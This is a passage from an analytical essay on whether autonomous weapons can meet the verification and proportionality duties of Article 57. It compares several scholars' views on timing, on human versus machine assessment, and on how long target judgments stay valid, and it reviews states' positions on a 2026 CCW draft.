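Wood bases the argument on an example in which the target is an enemy command centre in a city. The centre stands next to an office block and has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood supposes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would enter and pick out people in uniform or with weapons, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that using the drone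 is lawful and that choosing the bomb would be unlawful because the attacker has a less harmful option.

The preference for three to five deaths over as many as ten is hard to fault. One might object that the drone singles out the cleaner, while the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker aims both weapons at the command centre, and that a bomb distinguishes between people even less than the drone does.

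But in the example, somebody has already verified that the building is a command centre, so the attacker has a military objective before the drone takes off. A weapon looking for tanks across 25 square kilometres has no such objective until it finds a tank. If it hits an excavator on a farm, the driver's death is not incidental to an attack on a military target, because no such target was there. The argument therefore supports launching a weapon into a place that is itself a lawful target much more than it supports launching one into a district.

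Wood also says that before any launch a commander has to know what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, how the user can limit it, and whether and where its reliable behaviour would lead it to strike civilians. A commander can know this only if the manufacturer and the army have tested the weapon properly and passed on the results.

### Sari's objection that there is nothing to judge yet

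Sari thinks both the defenders and the ICRC have picked the wrong moment. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people or objects, not classes of them. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, that doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry.

Drafts of the rule from 1958 onwards and several national military manuals support this reading because they refer to the particular objective. Judges have taken a similar view. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at who had been hit in specific incidents to decide whether attacks were lawful, and refused to decide this by the character of the zones where they took place.

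Sari divides verification into four tasks:

1. gathering information about a possible target;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether such a thing is a military objective in law;
4. confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the other findings apply.

Before launch, people can do the third task for a whole class of targets and decide how certain a match must be. They can't do the fourth because nobody has found the object yet, so the weapon has to do it in the air, along with part of the first two.

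Sari argues that the proportionality judgment also has to wait, because nobody can assess the harm or the advantage without knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it.

Weapons differ in how much they must determine after launch. A radar hunter such as the Harpy matches a signal that itself identifies the target as a radar. A camera-guided weapon with learned target recognition has to rely on visual features that tend to indicate a tank, so more depends on how well those features were chosen.

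The proportionality judgment may not always have to wait, because the rule concerns expected harm, and a commander can sometimes estimate that without knowing which target the weapon will hit. If every tank in the area stands in empty desert, the commander knows before launch that hitting any of them will hurt no civilians. The duty would still be formally incomplete, as Sari argues, but almost nothing would remain to be done. The timing matters when the possible targets pose different risks to civilians, as with the tank beside the clinic.

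Mines are also hard to reconcile with this theory. A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine doesn't know which vehicle will set it off, and the ICRC points out that existing rules treat the laying of the mine as the relevant moment. Sari distinguishes mines from weapons that actively search for targets, which is a real difference but doesn't help the soldier verify what the mine will hit. Either the law tolerates some verification by class of target, or anti-vehicle mines have the same problem as autonomous weapons.

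### Whether Article 57 needs a human analyst

Sari uses the point about timing to pose a dilemma for the ICRC. If only people may make the legal determinations, and one of those determinations can't be made until the weapon has found its target, then nobody can ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. Sari says they should therefore give up the claim that a machine may never carry out any part of a legal assessment.

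In Sari's view, a weapon meets the presumption of civilian status if it holds its fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the weapon and its programming, not about who or what applies the rule.

Jensen had reached a similar position in 2020. On this reading, Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. What matters is how well the attacker applies the law. If software eventually applies it better than people do, requiring a human would lead to more deaths.

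The ICRC's best textual argument is that Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari answers that this phrase identifies who has the duty but doesn't specify what tools they may use to fulfil it. That is plausible, since staffs already rely on sensors and software. Sari also notes that the French version uses a phrase not confined to natural persons, but this is weak evidence because the diplomats of 1977 were almost certainly not thinking of machines.

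Both scholars place limits on armies. Sari thinks the duty to do everything feasible calls for people to take part in verifying a target if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the weapon. Sari would let an army leave verification to the weapon only if the weapon is good enough and human involvement would take so much time that the delay clearly outweighed the extra protection. The weakness of this test is that the attacker applies it, and an army that has bought weapons without a radio link will tend to find human involvement impractical.

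Jensen also requires that every autonomous weapon be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from its own sensors or from outside, yet accepts that nobody can recall a shell or missile after firing it. So Jensen's position doesn't support a one-shot autonomous weapon that can't stop its attack after launch.

### Three ways to finish the job after launch

If some duties remain after activation, somebody or something has to meet them. Each of Sari's three ways of doing this has a substantial drawback.

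The army can have the weapon send pictures when it finds a target, such as a tank, and wait while an officer decides whether to attack. The officer can understand the wider situation, but this takes time and needs a link that the enemy may jam. It also removes much of the benefit the army wanted from autonomy. As Sari notes, a person who confirms the actual target has in effect selected it, so the weapon is no longer selecting targets autonomously.

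The second way is to let the weapon make the remaining judgments, which works under jamming and adds no delay. But Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make the judgments of context and value that proportionality requires. With a preset harm limit, the weapon would only have to compare numbers, but people would still have to set that limit before knowing which target the weapon would find.

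Or the weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. It then never has to weigh anything. How much this costs depends on where the army uses it. Suppose a weapon has time to inspect five tanks, and each has a 60 percent chance of having something civilian nearby, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is clear is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

In a town, where the figure might be 95 percent for each tank, the chance falls to 23 percent. With only one tank to inspect, it is 5 percent. The rule therefore prevents few attacks in open country with many targets, but it prevents most of them in a town, where civilians most need it.

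In a 2020 book that both Sari and Zając cite, Amoroso thought that such a restriction would severely limit the weapons' usefulness. Zając expects them to remain useful at sea and in the air, and adds that an army could switch the same machine to remote control for harder missions. That works for a reusable drone with a good link, but is less useful for a cheap munition that an army has bought because it needs no link.

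Breaking off an attack also protects only the people whom the sensors detect, so staff would still have to check the search area before launch.

### How long an advance judgment stays valid

According to Sari, Amoroso allows commanders to settle proportionality in advance only when a weapon that can't loiter carries out a planned strike. The condition makes sense because a planned strike gives the staff time to study the target, and a weapon that flies straight there leaves little time for things to change. But autonomous weapons are defined by selecting their own targets, and in such a strike the commander has already selected the target. Amoroso's exception therefore covers few of the weapons in dispute, and it excludes loitering munitions that search for targets.

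Zając is more permissive. He thinks commanders can judge a specified target hours or even days ahead, provided they know its military value and that value stays stable while the order is in force. How long the value stays stable depends on the target, and would differ, for example, between a rail link and a defended house.

Suppose an army wants to destroy a railway bridge that carries ammunition to the front. The bridge can't move, and the enemy can't easily replace it. If the commander judges on Monday that cutting the line would weaken the enemy's defence, that judgment will probably still hold on Thursday, though it could change if the enemy reroutes its supplies or the two sides agree to a ceasefire.

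If three soldiers are firing a machine gun from the upper floor of a house, the house is a military objective only because of what they are doing in it. They may leave by the back door within minutes, and a family may come up from the cellar once the shooting stops, but the house will look the same.

We can put rough numbers on the difference. Let $h$ be the time after which half of such judgments have gone out of date, and assume that they go out of date at a steady rate. The share that still holds after a time $t$ is

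$$\text{share still valid} = 2^{-t/h}$$

| | Railway bridge | Defended house |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the judgments are out of date after | 60 days | 1 hour |
| At least 95 percent still hold for | 4.4 days | 4.4 minutes |

If the flight to the house takes 16 minutes, there is about a one-in-six chance that the commander's judgment will already be wrong when the weapon arrives, but flight time hardly matters for the bridge.

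The bridge attack is harder to judge in advance than the table suggests, because the table covers only the bridge's status and military value. The danger to civilians can change with every train. If a passenger train with 200 people on board is crossing when the weapon arrives, the attack could be a disaster even though Monday's judgment about the ammunition is still correct. An advance judgment is reliable only until one of its parts changes. A commander could sensibly decide the military value days ahead and have the weapon check the track for a train just before it dives.

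If the commander has named the bridge as the target, the weapon isn't autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The autonomous version would patrol the line and attack any locomotive. The value of cutting the line may be as stable as before, but the commander must judge trains that nobody has seen, including the passenger train.

Military manuals already recognize that target approvals can go out of date. The British manual, which Sari cites, requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say that a target's presence on an approved list isn't enough by itself to justify an attack. None of these provisions sets a time limit in hours. In 2021, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) considered it an open question how long such an assessment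 remains valid after a weapon is activated.

Zając accepts that orders can become outdated and that a weapon out of contact may carry out a disproportionate strike as a result. He considers this no more criminal than a submarine crew acting on outdated orders. The comparison is fair if the commander had good reason to expect that the situation wouldn't change. But a crew can sometimes notice that something is wrong, such as a white flag on the target ship, and a simple weapon can't. This is a reason to give the weapon a shorter time limit than the crew.

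Armies could measure how long judgments about targets remain valid. They could take a random sample of approved targets, check each one again after an hour, a day and a week, and record whether a lawyer and a commander would still approve it. The results would give a defensible limit on how long a weapon should search for each class of target. No such figures appear to be public.

### Where states stand

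States have argued about these questions since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Jensen records that in 2019 Germany and Greece held that the law requires some human control over the selection of targets, while the Pentagon's top lawyer saw no inherent value in operating a weapon by hand. The United Kingdom said that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable, and wanted human control to cover a weapon's whole life, including its design and testing.

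On 5 June 2026, the chair of the convention's expert group issued the latest draft that Sari analyses. It would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require states to follow the law of war when using the rest. Its definition of autonomous weapons excludes a weapon if people have determined the specific target or group of targets. Earlier in the year, all delegations had supported replacing "may" with "must" in the requirement that these weapons only be used lawfully. The change adds little in substance, since the law already applies to the use of every weapon.

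The draft requires an appropriate level of human judgment and control, which depends on the context and needn't be constant or direct. Several delegations called this vague or said it doesn't reflect existing law. Sari criticizes the draft for not specifying which tasks an army may hand to the weapon.

The phrase that matters most to the timing dispute is the requirement for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari finds two possible meanings. It may require only that a person be accountable for the assessment, and the weapon could then finish verifying the target in flight. Or it may allow only people to make the assessment, as the ICRC wants, and they would then have to complete it before launch or keep a link to the weapon. The chair's commentary doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

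The June text is a draft, and states also disagree about which limits already follow from existing law. The ICRC cites this disagreement as one reason for a binding treaty, which would put a common understanding in writing. If the June phrase stays unchanged, one state could cite it to justify sending a weapon to search 25 square kilometres without a link, and another could cite it to call the same launch unlawful.
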